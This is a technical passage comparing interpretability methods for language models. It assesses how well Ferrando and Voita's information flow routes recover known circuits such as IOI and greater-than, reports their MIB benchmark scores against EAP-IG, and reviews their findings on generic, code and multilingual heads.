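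### Contrastive inputs, gradients and training

The methods differ in what a researcher has to supply before getting a result:

| Method | Contrastive prompt | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | No | No | No |
| Contrastive Attribution Tracing | No, but a second output word | Yes | No |
| EAP and EAP-IG | Yes | Yes | No |
| DiffMask and GraphMask | No | Yes, to train the gates | Yes |
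| Edge Pruning | Yes | Yes, to train the gates | Yes |

Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes require neither the gradient nor the second prompt that attribution patching needs, although Bhaskar's team describes the two researchers as using that method.

A contrastive prompt limits the analysis to whatever differs between the two inputs, but for an ordinary newspaper sentence it's often unclear what should change. The two prompts also need to match token by token if the method blends them or swaps activations between them.

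Training the gates takes longer than computing gradients and requires a set of examples, so it suits a well-defined task better than a single puzzling output. DiffMask and GraphMask can explain a new example quickly once their networks are trained, but they need a new network for each model and task.

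## Do the routes match the circuits found by patching, and do they pass causal tests?

Ferrando and Voita argue for information flow routes partly by criticizing patching. They object that it takes too much labor, because someone has to write templates and contrastive examples for every task. The results then depend on that person's choices, and researchers can't study predictions that fit no template. Exact patching also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate run of the model for every edge. When Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025), they could run exact edge patching on only the two smallest of their four language models.

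The last objection is self-repair. If a researcher disables a head, later components may change their output and make up for the loss, so the head seems less important than it was in the normal run. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect in 2023. It happens in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, where other heads took over much of the copying when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

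Self-repair can't distort the routes, because the method never intervenes in the model. But self-repair also shows that the model can produce its answer without the disabled head, which a score from an unmodified run can't show.

### The circuits for the two test tasks

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. It begins with previous-token heads, which record at each position which token came just before. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the position of "went" holds a record of "John". Induction heads at the second "John" use this record to attend to "went", and this marks the name as a repeat. Duplicate-token heads also mark the repeat, but they attend directly to the first "John".

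S-inhibition heads (S is the sentence's subject, "John") carry this signal to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that these heads attend less to "John". The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The circuit also includes backup heads, which copy the name when the name movers are disabled, and negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name.

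The greater-than circuit of Hanna, Liu and Variengien is simpler. Heads in the middle layers attend from the end of the sentence to the last two digits of the start year and carry information about them forward. The last four feed-forward blocks use this information to raise the scores of later years.

### Known heads and generic heads

Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for both tasks in GPT-2 small and counted how often each head was active. On IOI, most of the heads in the routes were ones that Wang's team had found. Several other heads appeared in nearly every graph. To find out what these did, Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for the three-name prompts that Wang's team had used as contrastive inputs, and took the difference in how often each head was active. The extra heads disappeared from this difference, which suggests that they do general work the model needs for either kind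 of sentence. The routes for both tasks looked similar in OPT-125m.

This is encouraging, because the method found heads with known functions without any information about the task. But the comparison is loose, since Ferrando and Voita show it in a plot and don't report how many of the 26 heads the routes recovered or how many other heads the routes included.

The subtraction also removes the previous-token heads, which do belong to Wang's circuit. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads matter for both kinds of prompt and aren't specific to IOI, which they present as something patching can't show. However, a head can be equally active on two prompts and carry different information. In the original sentence, the record of "John" at "went" allows a later head to recognize the second "John". If the second half has a new name, that kind of record has no match. Patching can detect this difference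 because it replaces what a head writes, while the activation count only shows that the head wrote something.

Even a perfect match between the two sets of heads wouldn't make the routes a faithful circuit, as Hanna and colleagues had shown for EAP. They also tried to predict faithfulness from recall, the proportion of one circuit's parts that another circuit contains, which is closer to Ferrando and Voita's comparison. Recall predicted some of the results. For example, the category circuit is large enough to include much of the other circuits, and it did work on several of those circuits' tasks. But recall also introduced many new errors. A graph with many generic heads will likewise tend to have good recall simply because it is large.

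### Heads that lower the right answer

Negative name movers would be a useful test because they belong to the published circuit but work against the model's prediction. Ferrando and Voita don't discuss them in their comparison.

A negative name mover can enter the routes, depending on what else it writes. ALTI assigns zero importance to a vector that points against the sum, but a head can lower the score of "Mary" and still lie close to the sum as a whole. Suppose the state is $(4, 2)$ and only the second coordinate favors "Mary". A head that adds $(1, -0.1)$ makes "Mary" less likely, but its proximity to the state is 0.9, so it gets a share. A head that adds $(0, -0.1)$ has the same effect on "Mary" but a proximity of zero.

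If a head that opposes "Mary" enters the graph, it looks the same as one that supports "Mary", because the shares are never negative. This makes it hard to use the routes to explain why the model wasn't more confident.

### The dispute over 01 and 00

On the greater-than task, the known heads were again among the most active, along with many others. But the comparison covers only attention heads, not the feed-forward blocks that perform most of the computation in the published circuit.

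Ferrando and Voita then repeated the subtraction with the contrastive sentences from the original study, in which the start year ends in 01. This time, every head that was important for the original sentences was also important for the 01 sentences. They write that this contradicts the earlier work but is expected, because a model that has to continue "from the year 1701 to the year 17" still has to avoid 00. When they used start years ending in 00 instead, the greater-than heads became less important. They take the difference between the 01 and 00 results as evidence that patching is fragile and its results subjective.

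One problem with the argument is that Ferrando and Voita compared routes and didn't run patching with the 00 sentences, so they didn't show that patching results change. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* repeats the claim more strongly, stating that the detected circuit can change substantially between the two templates.

The 01 result does not contradict the original study either. That experiment relies on the same heads carrying a number in both sentences, "32" in one and "01" in the other, so the routes should show those heads active in both.

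A start year ending in 00 probably doesn't remove the need for comparison either. Of the 100 two-digit endings, 99 are later than 00 and 98 are later than 01, and the model still has to avoid 00 in both cases. Tokenization seems a likelier explanation, though Ferrando and Voita don't mention it. GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes 1700 as a single token. If they used it unchanged, some of their 00 sentences had no separate token for the last two digits, so the greater-than heads had nothing to attend to. If they forced the year into two tokens, the model received a sequence that never occurs in ordinary text.

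The choice of contrast affects which parts of the model are identified. Comparing 1732 with 1701 identifies the parts that respond to the size of the number, while comparing 1732 with a sentence that contains no year would also identify the parts that recognize years. These comparisons address different questions, so a difference in their results doesn't make the measurement fragile. *MIB* treats the contrastive input and the measure of success as part of the definition of the task. Researchers still have to choose the contrast well and report it, and a circuit found with one contrast may not hold for another.

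### A benchmark for circuits

Neither of these comparisons tests whether the model could do the task with only the parts in the routes. Mueller, Geiger and their co-authors, among them Michael Hanna, did test this when they compared the routes with other methods in the benchmark. It has four tasks:

- IOI.
- Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, such as what color a box is after the prompt has named the color.
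- School science questions from a dataset called ARC, in an easy and a challenge version.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark includes only pairs of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly. This leaves 11 pairs when addition and subtraction are averaged.

The benchmark tests a circuit $C$ as Hanna and colleagues tested theirs, by replacing everything outside it with contrastive activations. The faithfulness ratio is also the same:

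$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the contrastive prompt, $N$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, in which all components are replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit favors the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Values can go below 0 or above 1.

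Instead of choosing one threshold, the researchers build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Their main score for how closely a method's circuits follow the full model is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a proportion $k$ of the edges. CMD stands for circuit-model distance, and 0 is the best score. Since there are only ten sizes, the benchmark joins the measured points with straight lines and takes the area.

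A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include every edge would score 0.75. Its distance $|1-f|$ is 1 at every size up to 50% and 0 at 100%, so the first half of the range contributes 0.5 and the sloping line across the second half adds 0.25. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75, so they recover almost nothing until they are nearly complete.

By the same arithmetic, large circuits dominate the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 1% and matched the model perfectly from 2% on would score about 0.015. But small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand, such as ACDC's greater-than circuit, which had about 0.2% of the edges.

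### Fitting the routes into the benchmark

The benchmark describes a model as a graph whose edges directly connect components, such as heads and feed-forward blocks. The nodes in the original routes graph are residual stream states, so the benchmark's developers had to adapt the method. They scored each edge by how closely the first component's output resembled the second's input.

This keeps the idea of proximity but changes much else. The original method produces a separate graph for each prompt, while the benchmark requires one circuit per size that works for the whole task. It also directly scores connections that the original graph doesn't contain, such as layer 2 to layer 9.

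Scores at different nodes also aren't really comparable, because the shares entering each node add up to one. A head in the first layer reads only the token vectors, so the edge from these vectors has an importance of 1 whatever the task. A head in the last layer receives input from more than a hundred earlier components, so the same total is split among many edges. Keeping the highest-scoring edges in the model would therefore favor the lowest layers.

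Greedy search, which Hanna and colleagues used with EAP-IG, partly solves this problem because it only adds edges that lead into the circuit built so far. But once the search has reached an early component, that component's incoming edges still have an advantage over those of a late one. Some of the routes' poor results may come from this conversion rather than from the original method.

### How the routes scored

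The table gives the distance from the full model for four ways of choosing edges. EAP-IG here is the version that blends the two input prompts. "EAP with averages" uses a component's average activation in place of its activation on the contrastive prompt.

| Task | Model | Random | Routes | EAP with averages | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
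| IOI | Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
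| ARC, challenge | Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The routes beat random circuits in 9 of the 11 cases, but EAP-IG beat the routes in all 11. The average distance was 0.56 for the routes, 0.72 for random circuits and 0.07 for EAP-IG. The benchmark's developers describe the routes as significantly better than random in most cases. This is true of GPT-2, Qwen and some of the Llama results, but on Gemma-2 the routes never led by more than 0.03. Ferrando and Voita had expected their method to work in most transformers, though they had tested it only on the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families.

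On IOI in GPT-2 small, where the routes had seemed to match the published circuit, they scored 0.28. If their circuits had matched the full model from 10% of the edges upward, the score would have been below 0.1, unless the smaller circuits had differed greatly from the model. So the circuits probably still differed from the model even with 10% or more of its edges, and a graph that large is not a compact explanation.

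The 0.84 on Llama-3.1 is worse than the 0.75 a method would get for recovering nothing, so $f$ must have been below 0 or above 2 at some circuit sizes. Either the circuit favored the wrong answer more than the empty circuit did, or it favored the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Keeping some parts of a mechanism and replacing others can cause this, for example when a circuit includes the heads that copy a name but not those that direct them to the right name.

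Gradient methods also sometimes produce bad circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5% of the edges on variants of several tasks. In 17 of 59 cases, a circuit found with plain EAP had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the variant it came from, and in four cases it did no better than the fully replaced model.

### A model with a known circuit

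The benchmark also includes a small model that researchers trained to perform IOI using a circuit they specified. Because they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can check a method's ranking of edges without replacing any activations. They measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one should score about 0.5.

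Here the routes scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG. Plain EAP scored 0.73, and a variant of EAP-IG that blends internal activations instead of inputs scored 0.81. This result is the best causal evidence for the routes because it suggests that proximity gives some indication of which connections a model uses.

But exact patching, which the gradient methods are meant to approximate, scored only 0.28 on this test. The developers suspect that using fewer examples hurt exact patching in general. They also note that it estimates each edge's effect separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Random scores got 0.44, so the measure also seems somewhat noisy. The tie is weak evidence because it comes from a single, specially trained model.

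### The objection that the test is contrastive

Arguably, the benchmark tests the routes for something they were not designed to find. It gives everything outside the circuit activations from a contrastive prompt, and EAP-IG uses the same kind of prompt to choose its edges. The routes use only the original sentence, so they include whatever contributed to the prediction, such as heads that help the model predict that a name should come next. Those heads do the same thing on the contrastive prompt, so leaving them out doesn't hurt a circuit. If the routes keep them, fewer edges are left for the task-specific parts.

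*MIB* makes a related point about its own results. It expected methods that use contrastive activations to do better, because the evaluation uses them too. The two versions of EAP give an estimate of how much this matters, since they differ only in what they substitute for an activation. Across the 11 pairs, the average distance was 0.08 with contrastive activations and 0.19 with average activations. EAP was therefore clearly worse without contrastive activations, but still much better than the routes, whose average distance was 0.56.

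On IOI in GPT-2 small, however, this change accounts for the whole gap, since EAP with averages scored 0.28, the same as the routes. On the other ten pairs, EAP with averages did better than the routes, often by a wide margin.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the routes either, because EAP with averages still takes the gradient of the difference between two answers, which gives it information about the choice under study that the routes lack. But choosing a different test wouldn't remove this limitation for someone who reads a routes graph to find out why a model preferred "Mary" to "John", since that question is also about the difference between two answers.

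A better test would use Ferrando and Voita's own subtraction, building circuits from the differences between the scores for the original and contrastive prompts. This would remove the generic heads before they took up any edges in the circuits. The benchmark evaluated only the version without a contrast, so it doesn't show how much subtraction would help.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a regular workshop on the analysis of language models, turned the benchmark into a competition. The organizers included Mohebbi of Tilburg and Sarti of Groningen. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) name the routes as an example of the methods the circuit track was meant to evaluate. But none of the eight methods that the three teams submitted was based on the routes.

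In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team based at LMU Munich, combined the scores of several methods, hoping that each would make up for the weaknesses of the others. To include information flow routes, they rescaled the other methods' scores so that the scores of the edges entering each node added up to one. The results were clearly weaker than those of EAP-IG alone, and the team left the routes out of its final entries. They give no figures for this experiment.

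The best entry from Mondorf's team averaged three gradient methods with a version of Edge Pruning. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, its distance was 0.04, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG already scored 0.03, which left almost no room for improvement.

Another entry shows that a good result on GPT-2 may not carry over to other models. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output, which is similar to tracing a route. Their method scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, level with the best entries, but a much worse 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5 and 0.54 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1.

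The competition's second measure was the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher when a circuit favors the correct answer more strongly. A method can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the correct answer, such as the negative name movers. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 1.85 and the combined entry from Munich scored 2.43. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that some edges had positive scores on some prompts and negative scores on others from the same task. They removed these edges and controlled how many of the remaining ones were positive, which gave them some of the lowest distances in the competition. Neither step is possible with the routes because their scores have no signs.

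### Later comparisons

Some later papers use the name "information flow routes" for a score on each word of the prompt, which requires passing the shares down through all the layers, as ALTI does. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), for example, includes information flow routes among seven methods for attributing the answers of models that read both text and images. How well these scores work is a separate question from whether the routes find the right circuit.

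In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) of Leiden University also compare the routes with other methods for scoring words. Their own method, UNPACK, is more relevant to the circuit question. It traces a prediction backward from a single forward pass, without gradients or patching. Unlike the routes, UNPACK starts from the logit of a chosen word and allows negative scores. It also divides a head's credit equally among its queries, keys and values, so it can trace what made the head attend where it did.

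UNPACK was tested on connections that Wang's team had established by patching in GPT-2 small. On 100 IOI prompts, each search began at a head in the known circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed it. S-inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries in every search, with a median rank of 1. Previous-token heads appeared among the inputs to the induction heads' keys in 98% of searches, with a median rank of 3. A method that never intervenes on the model can therefore recover connections found by patching and distinguish inputs to queries from inputs to keys. Information flow routes can't represent either link as passing through queries or keys, because they treat the attention weights as fixed.

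Chen and his co-authors also found that high credit doesn't prove causal importance. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the IOI task. The researchers could distinguish them from the components of the known circuit only by comparing the results with those for matched three-name prompts. On these prompts, the circuit's components in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the inputs to the heads under study, while the frequency of first-layer components hardly changed. Ferrando and Voita had needed the same kind of comparison to remove generic heads from their routes. Both methods can trace a prediction from a single sentence, but they needed a contrastive prompt to separate the parts specific to a task.

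## What did the routes reveal about how models process ordinary text and different languages?

Generic heads, which are active for almost every prediction, make it harder to find a task's circuit, but they are worth studying because they may do something that every sentence needs. Ferrando and Voita looked for such heads in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using ordinary web text, for which it is hard to write contrastive prompts.

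### A profile for every token

Ferrando and Voita ran the model on 1,000 sentences from C4, a large collection of web pages. For much of this work they didn't trace any routes. At each position they simply recorded the ALTI shares of everything that entered the stream, layer by layer. They added up each head's shares over all source tokens and took one share for each feed-forward block. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the profile of the token at position $i$ consists of 1,056 numbers:

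$$\Big(\sum_j e^{1,1}_{i,j},\;\dots,\;\sum_j e^{32,32}_{i,j},\;\; e^{\text{ffn}_1}_i,\;\dots,\;e^{\text{ffn}_{32}}_i\Big)$$

Here $e^{l,h}_{i,j}$ is the share of what head $h$ in layer $l$ brings from position $j$. To compare the profiles, the researchers used t-SNE, which places points with many coordinates on a flat map so that close neighbors mostly stay close, and colored the points by part of speech.

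Function words, such as articles and prepositions, formed a separate cluster for each part of speech. Most content words fell into one large cluster, with verbs only partly separated from nouns. Ferrando and Voita suggest that what the model does with a content word depends more on the wider context. The clusters matched the part of speech of the word being read better than that of the next word. This comparison has some noise because the researchers took the next word from the text rather than from the model's prediction.

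They write that one could infer a function word's part of speech from its profile "rather accurately", but they don't report an accuracy. There is also a simpler explanation for the clusters. English has few function words, and all the points for "the" start from the same token vector, which probably strongly influences the lower layers. A cluster of articles may therefore be little more than a cluster for "the" next to one for "a". Training a classifier on the profiles of some prepositions and testing it on others would show whether the profiles reflect the part of speech or only the individual words.

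The profiles differed strongly between the first piece of a word and later pieces. Numbers therefore formed two clusters, one for first digits and one for later digits.

### Previous-token heads and word-merging heads

This split led Ferrando and Voita to look for heads that combine the pieces of a word. They also looked for previous-token heads, which had appeared on both kinds of prompt in the Mary-and-John task. Researchers had already found both types in translation models, and the 2019 pruning study that Voita led had found the previous-token heads. The new definitions of these heads use each token's contribution within the head instead of its attention weight.

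A head counts as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence comes from the token just before in at least 70% of cases. Llama 2 has several of these heads, and almost all are by far the most important in their layers.

A word-merging head must meet two conditions. Suppose the tokenizer splits "unbelievably" into "un", "believ" and "ably". At the later pieces, the head has to take more than half of its influence from earlier pieces of the same word, again in at least 70% of cases. At "un" there is nothing to merge yet, so the head's share must be no more than 0.005% in at least 70% of cases, a strict limit given that the average share of 32 heads can be as high as about 3%. Heads that already qualify as previous-token heads don't count. The word-merging heads are in the lower part of the model and are among the most important in their layers. They also help explain the split between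 first and later pieces, because by definition they are active at later pieces and almost inactive at first ones.

These findings are correlational, because Ferrando and Voita didn't disable any of the heads. One could test them by disabling the previous-token heads, measuring how much probability the model still gives to the actual next word, and comparing this with the result of disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers. Disabling the word-merging heads should mainly hurt predictions that follow a word split into several pieces.

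### Less activity in the upper layers

With a threshold of 0.01, heads were active most often in the lower layers, where feed-forward blocks also had higher shares. Ferrando and Voita expected this. They suggest that the lower layers extract general information from the input, while the upper layers do more specialized work that needs fewer components at a time.

But ALTI would probably show some decline even if the upper layers did just as much. It measures a block's share relative to the stream, which usually gets longer as more blocks add to it. For example, if a feed-forward block adds a vector with a Manhattan length of 2 and lengthens the stream from 3 to 4, its share is one third. If a vector of the same length lengthens the stream from 30 to 31, the share is one thirtieth. Disabling blocks at different depths would be a better way to compare how much the model relies on them.

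The last layer's feed-forward block is an exception to the decline, with a very high share. Since a feed-forward block's share comes only from lengthening the residual stream, this block must add a great deal to the stream just before the model computes its logits.

### The first period in a text

One small, separate cluster of punctuation marks had 826 points, 823 of which were the first period in a text. At these positions, nearly all heads and feed-forward blocks had shares close to zero, except in the first few and last few layers. Even with a threshold of 0.01, the routes ran almost straight up through the residual connections.

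Ferrando and Voita conclude that, until the last three layers, the position of the first period serves later tokens as a second beginning-of-text marker, like the one Llama 2 puts before every text. In their example, a head in layer 18 divides its attention between the marker and the first period once the period has appeared. This resembles the role of separators in BERT.

The pattern appears even when the period doesn't end a sentence, as with the one after "St" in a text that begins "For the second game in a row, St. Thomas". Ferrando and Voita wonder whether this could cause mistakes in the model's writing, but they leave the question open.

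The preprint cites Nicola Cancedda, who traces the behavior to an early feed-forward block that writes into a particular part of the stream. If that block writes a very long vector, everything added later would have a share near zero, whether or not it carried information. The near-zero shares are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the position is idle, and a single head's attention map doesn't show how later tokens in general use it. A direct test would overwrite the period's state in the middle layers with that of the opening marker. If later tokens use the two states in the same way, the predictions should hardly change, whereas overwriting a comma's state should change them more.

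### Heads for code, arithmetic and other languages

Ferrando and Voita compared the average importance of each component on web text with its importance on computer code, on addition and subtraction problems, and on news-style sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some heads that mattered little on web text were important for other kinds of text. For example, the most important heads for addition were among the lowest-scoring on web text, and they differed from the important heads for code or for non-English text.

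Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but a few were active for only one of the two. Ferrando and Voita found no heads specific to Russian, Italian or Spanish, only heads for non-English text in general. They suspect that the training data contained too little of each language for the model to develop dedicated heads.

These heads may not be specific to addition or non-English text, because the texts differ in more than their subject. A head could score high on arithmetic because it responds to digits, or to short prompts with a fixed format. Llama 2's tokenizer also tends to split non-English words into more pieces, so a head that merges pieces could be mistaken for one specialized in foreign languages. Comparing addition problems with lists of numbers in the same format would help rule out digits and format as the cause. A causal test would disable the supposed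 addition heads and check whether the model loses its ability to add while still predicting web text as well as before.

The importance of the feed-forward blocks also varied with the type of text. The last block mattered much less for non-English text, and some blocks scored zero for arithmetic. However, a block that doesn't lengthen the stream scores zero even if it changes the prediction, so the model may still need these blocks to add.

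### What the specialized heads write

Importance scores show when a head is active, but not what it adds. To find that out, Ferrando and Voita examined the matrix $W_{OV}$, which turns the vector a head reads into the vector it writes. Singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output:

$$xW_{OV} = \sum_i (x\,u_i\,\sigma_i)\,v_i^\top$$

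Here $u_i$ is the direction that part $i$ reads, $v_i$ is the direction it writes, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets its strength. For example, a head with two parts might receive $x = (2, 1)$. The first part has $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and a strength of 3, so it writes $6v_1$. The second has $u_2 = (0, 1)$ and a strength of 0.5, so it writes $0.5v_2$. The head therefore writes mostly in the direction $v_1$.

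Multiplying $v_i$ by the output matrix gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words suggest what the part is about. These are some of the words for four heads:

| Head | Active for | Words with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 17 | Code | "return", "Returns", "function", "junit" |
| Layer 17, head 25 | Code | "filename", "Xcode", "Java", "Android" |
| Layer 23, head 6 | Non-English text | Russian word pieces, Chinese characters, "immagini", "pour" |
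| Layer 13, head 17 | Non-English text | "Indones", "Queensland", "Sydney", "£" |

The decomposition uses only the model's weights, so it is a different kind of evidence from the importance scores. The two agree well for the code heads but less well for the head in layer 13. Ferrando and Voita write that the heads for non-English text avoid English words, but this head's list includes "Australian" and "bush", and it isn't clear why Australian place names should matter for Russian or Spanish.

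The paper shows only selected heads and parts, and others might be harder to interpret. If $x u_i$ is negative, the part writes the opposite of $v_i$ and suppresses the listed words. A head in layer 13 is also followed by 19 more layers, which can change its effect before the model makes its prediction. Adding $v_i$ to the stream during a run and checking which words become more likely would measure the actual effect.

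### Subject and verb in English and Spanish

Llama 2's non-English heads suggest that a model may handle several languages with the same parts. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) examined this possibility more closely for subject-verb agreement. They mainly studied Gemma 2B, a Google model whose vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many Spanish words as single tokens.

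Ferrando and Costa-jussà used patching here instead of the routes, although Ferrando had criticized the method earlier the same year. Patching suits the question because "has" and "have" give a clear pair of answers and the prompts need to differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The English sentences came from an existing dataset. For Spanish, they had GPT-4 suggest nouns and verbs, kept those that the tokenizer treats as single tokens, and built similar sentences from them. They patched activations from the sentence whose subject had the right number into a run on the sentence whose subject had the wrong one, and measured how far the logit difference moved toward the right verb.

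In both languages, information about the subject reached the last position mainly through head 7 in layer 13. Head 4 in layer 17 also helped, while head 7 in layer 17 worked against the right answer. Feed-forward blocks in layer 13 and above then raised the logits of the matching verb forms.

In the feed-forward block of layer 13, one neuron, number 2069, produced most of the effect on English. Neurons in Gemma can have large negative as well as positive values. This one promotes plural verb forms such as "are" and "were" when it's positive, and singular forms such as "is" and "has" when it's negative. The output of head 7 raises the neuron's value after a plural subject and lowers it after a singular one.

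Some of the processing differed between languages. The feed-forward block of layer 17 contributed more in Spanish, partly through a neuron that responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

To see how the head represents number, Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. That direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects. They then took the direction $p$ found on English sentences and added it to, or subtracted it from, the head's output at the last position $n$ of Spanish sentences:

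$$\text{Attn}^{13,7}_n \;\rightarrow\; \text{Attn}^{13,7}_n \pm \alpha\, p$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding $p$ made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In one example, the Spanish singular forms "es" and "era" gave way to "son" and "eran", while most other likely words stayed where they were.

This is stronger evidence than anything in the Llama 2 experiments, because changing the direction changed the prediction. The change probably didn't just disrupt the model, since it worked both ways and had little effect on other words. But the researchers chose $\alpha$ on a separate set of sentences to get a suitable effect, so the experiment shows that the direction can control the verb, not that the model depends on it alone.

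They found a similar head in both Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. They caution that the results may not extend to other model families or to languages less similar than English and Spanish.

### Routes and path patching in English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used both information flow routes and path patching to compare how models process English and Chinese, two very different languages. They started with the Mary-and-John task and its Chinese translation in the small multilingual model BLOOM-560M. They extracted routes for 50 prompts in each language with a threshold of 0.03 and counted how often each head was active.

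The counts for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. As a control, the team compared the English version with an unrelated English task about past-tense verbs and found a correlation of 0.48. The task therefore seems to matter more than the language, but the control also shows how much of the overlap comes from heads that are active for almost anything. Subtracting the counts for three-name prompts in each language, as Ferrando and Voita had done, would have given a cleaner comparison.

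Path patching showed that most of the shared heads play the same roles in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name or copying the other one. The team also found similar circuits in GPT-2 small and a Chinese model of the same size, although the two models had learned from different texts in different languages. However, GPT-2 has negative name movers, while the Chinese model has a head that lowers the repeated name's score.

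The routes were more useful for the past-tense task. In English, the prompts had the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", which should continue with "walked". A Chinese verb has the same form in both sentences, so there is no contrasting answer, and path patching can't be set up in the same way. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small Chinese-English model, the routes showed that many early heads were active in both languages, but hardly any heads in layers 19 and 20 were often active in Chinese.

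Zhang and colleagues then disabled several components, which gives an indirect check on the routes:

| Disabled | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Two past-tense heads in layer 19 | Present-tense verbs rise 83 places on average | Correct verb rises 5 places |
| Three copying heads in layer 21 | Past-tense verbs fall 142 places | Verbs fall 202 places |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 20 to 23 | Correct word ranks first in 18% of cases, down from 58% | Correct word ranks first in 24% of cases, down from about 25% |

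This fits how often the heads were active in the routes: one of the copying heads was often active in both languages, while one of the past-tense heads was often active only in English. Disabling the past-tense heads in English left the rank of the correct verb almost unchanged, so the paper's description of them as crucial seems too strong. They seem mainly to suppress the present tense. The Chinese result for the feed-forward blocks also rests on few successes, because the model ranked the right verb first for only about 16 of the 62 test verbs.

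Zhang's team used both methods and concluded that the routes have the advantage of not needing pairs of prompts, but tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components. They also noted that the method was new, so they had few earlier results to check theirs against.

Later work has broadened the question using methods other than information flow routes. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched attention heads in models from five families on verb agreement in 29 languages. They mapped how much each head mattered for each language, then compared the maps within each model. Two languages whose verbs change with the subject had more similar maps than two languages of which only one has such changes. English verbs change only in the third person singular, and the English maps became more similar to those of the first group in exactly those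 cases.

This supports what Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in two languages, though the sharing is only partial. Gidi and colleagues compared where the important heads are and where they attend, but didn't test whether a single direction encodes grammatical number in all the languages. They also explicitly prompted the model to conjugate a verb, which may not involve the same heads as an ordinary sentence.

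### Following a model through training

Extracting the routes takes little compute, so researchers can do it for many versions of a model. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) at LMU Munich studied OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved during training. They extracted routes from 40 of these checkpoints and from the finished model, using 160 simple facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa".

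For each token of such a sentence, they recorded which heads and feed-forward blocks were in the routes. They then assigned each component to the broadest of four roles that it qualified for:

| Role | Tokens counted | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| General | Whole sentence | All facts |
| Entity | Subject and answer | All facts |
| Relation | Answer | Facts of one kind, such as capitals |
| Single fact | Answer | One fact |

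A head qualified if it was in the routes for more than 10% of the tokens counted, and a feed-forward block qualified if it was in the routes for more than 90%. Components that met none of the conditions counted as inactive.

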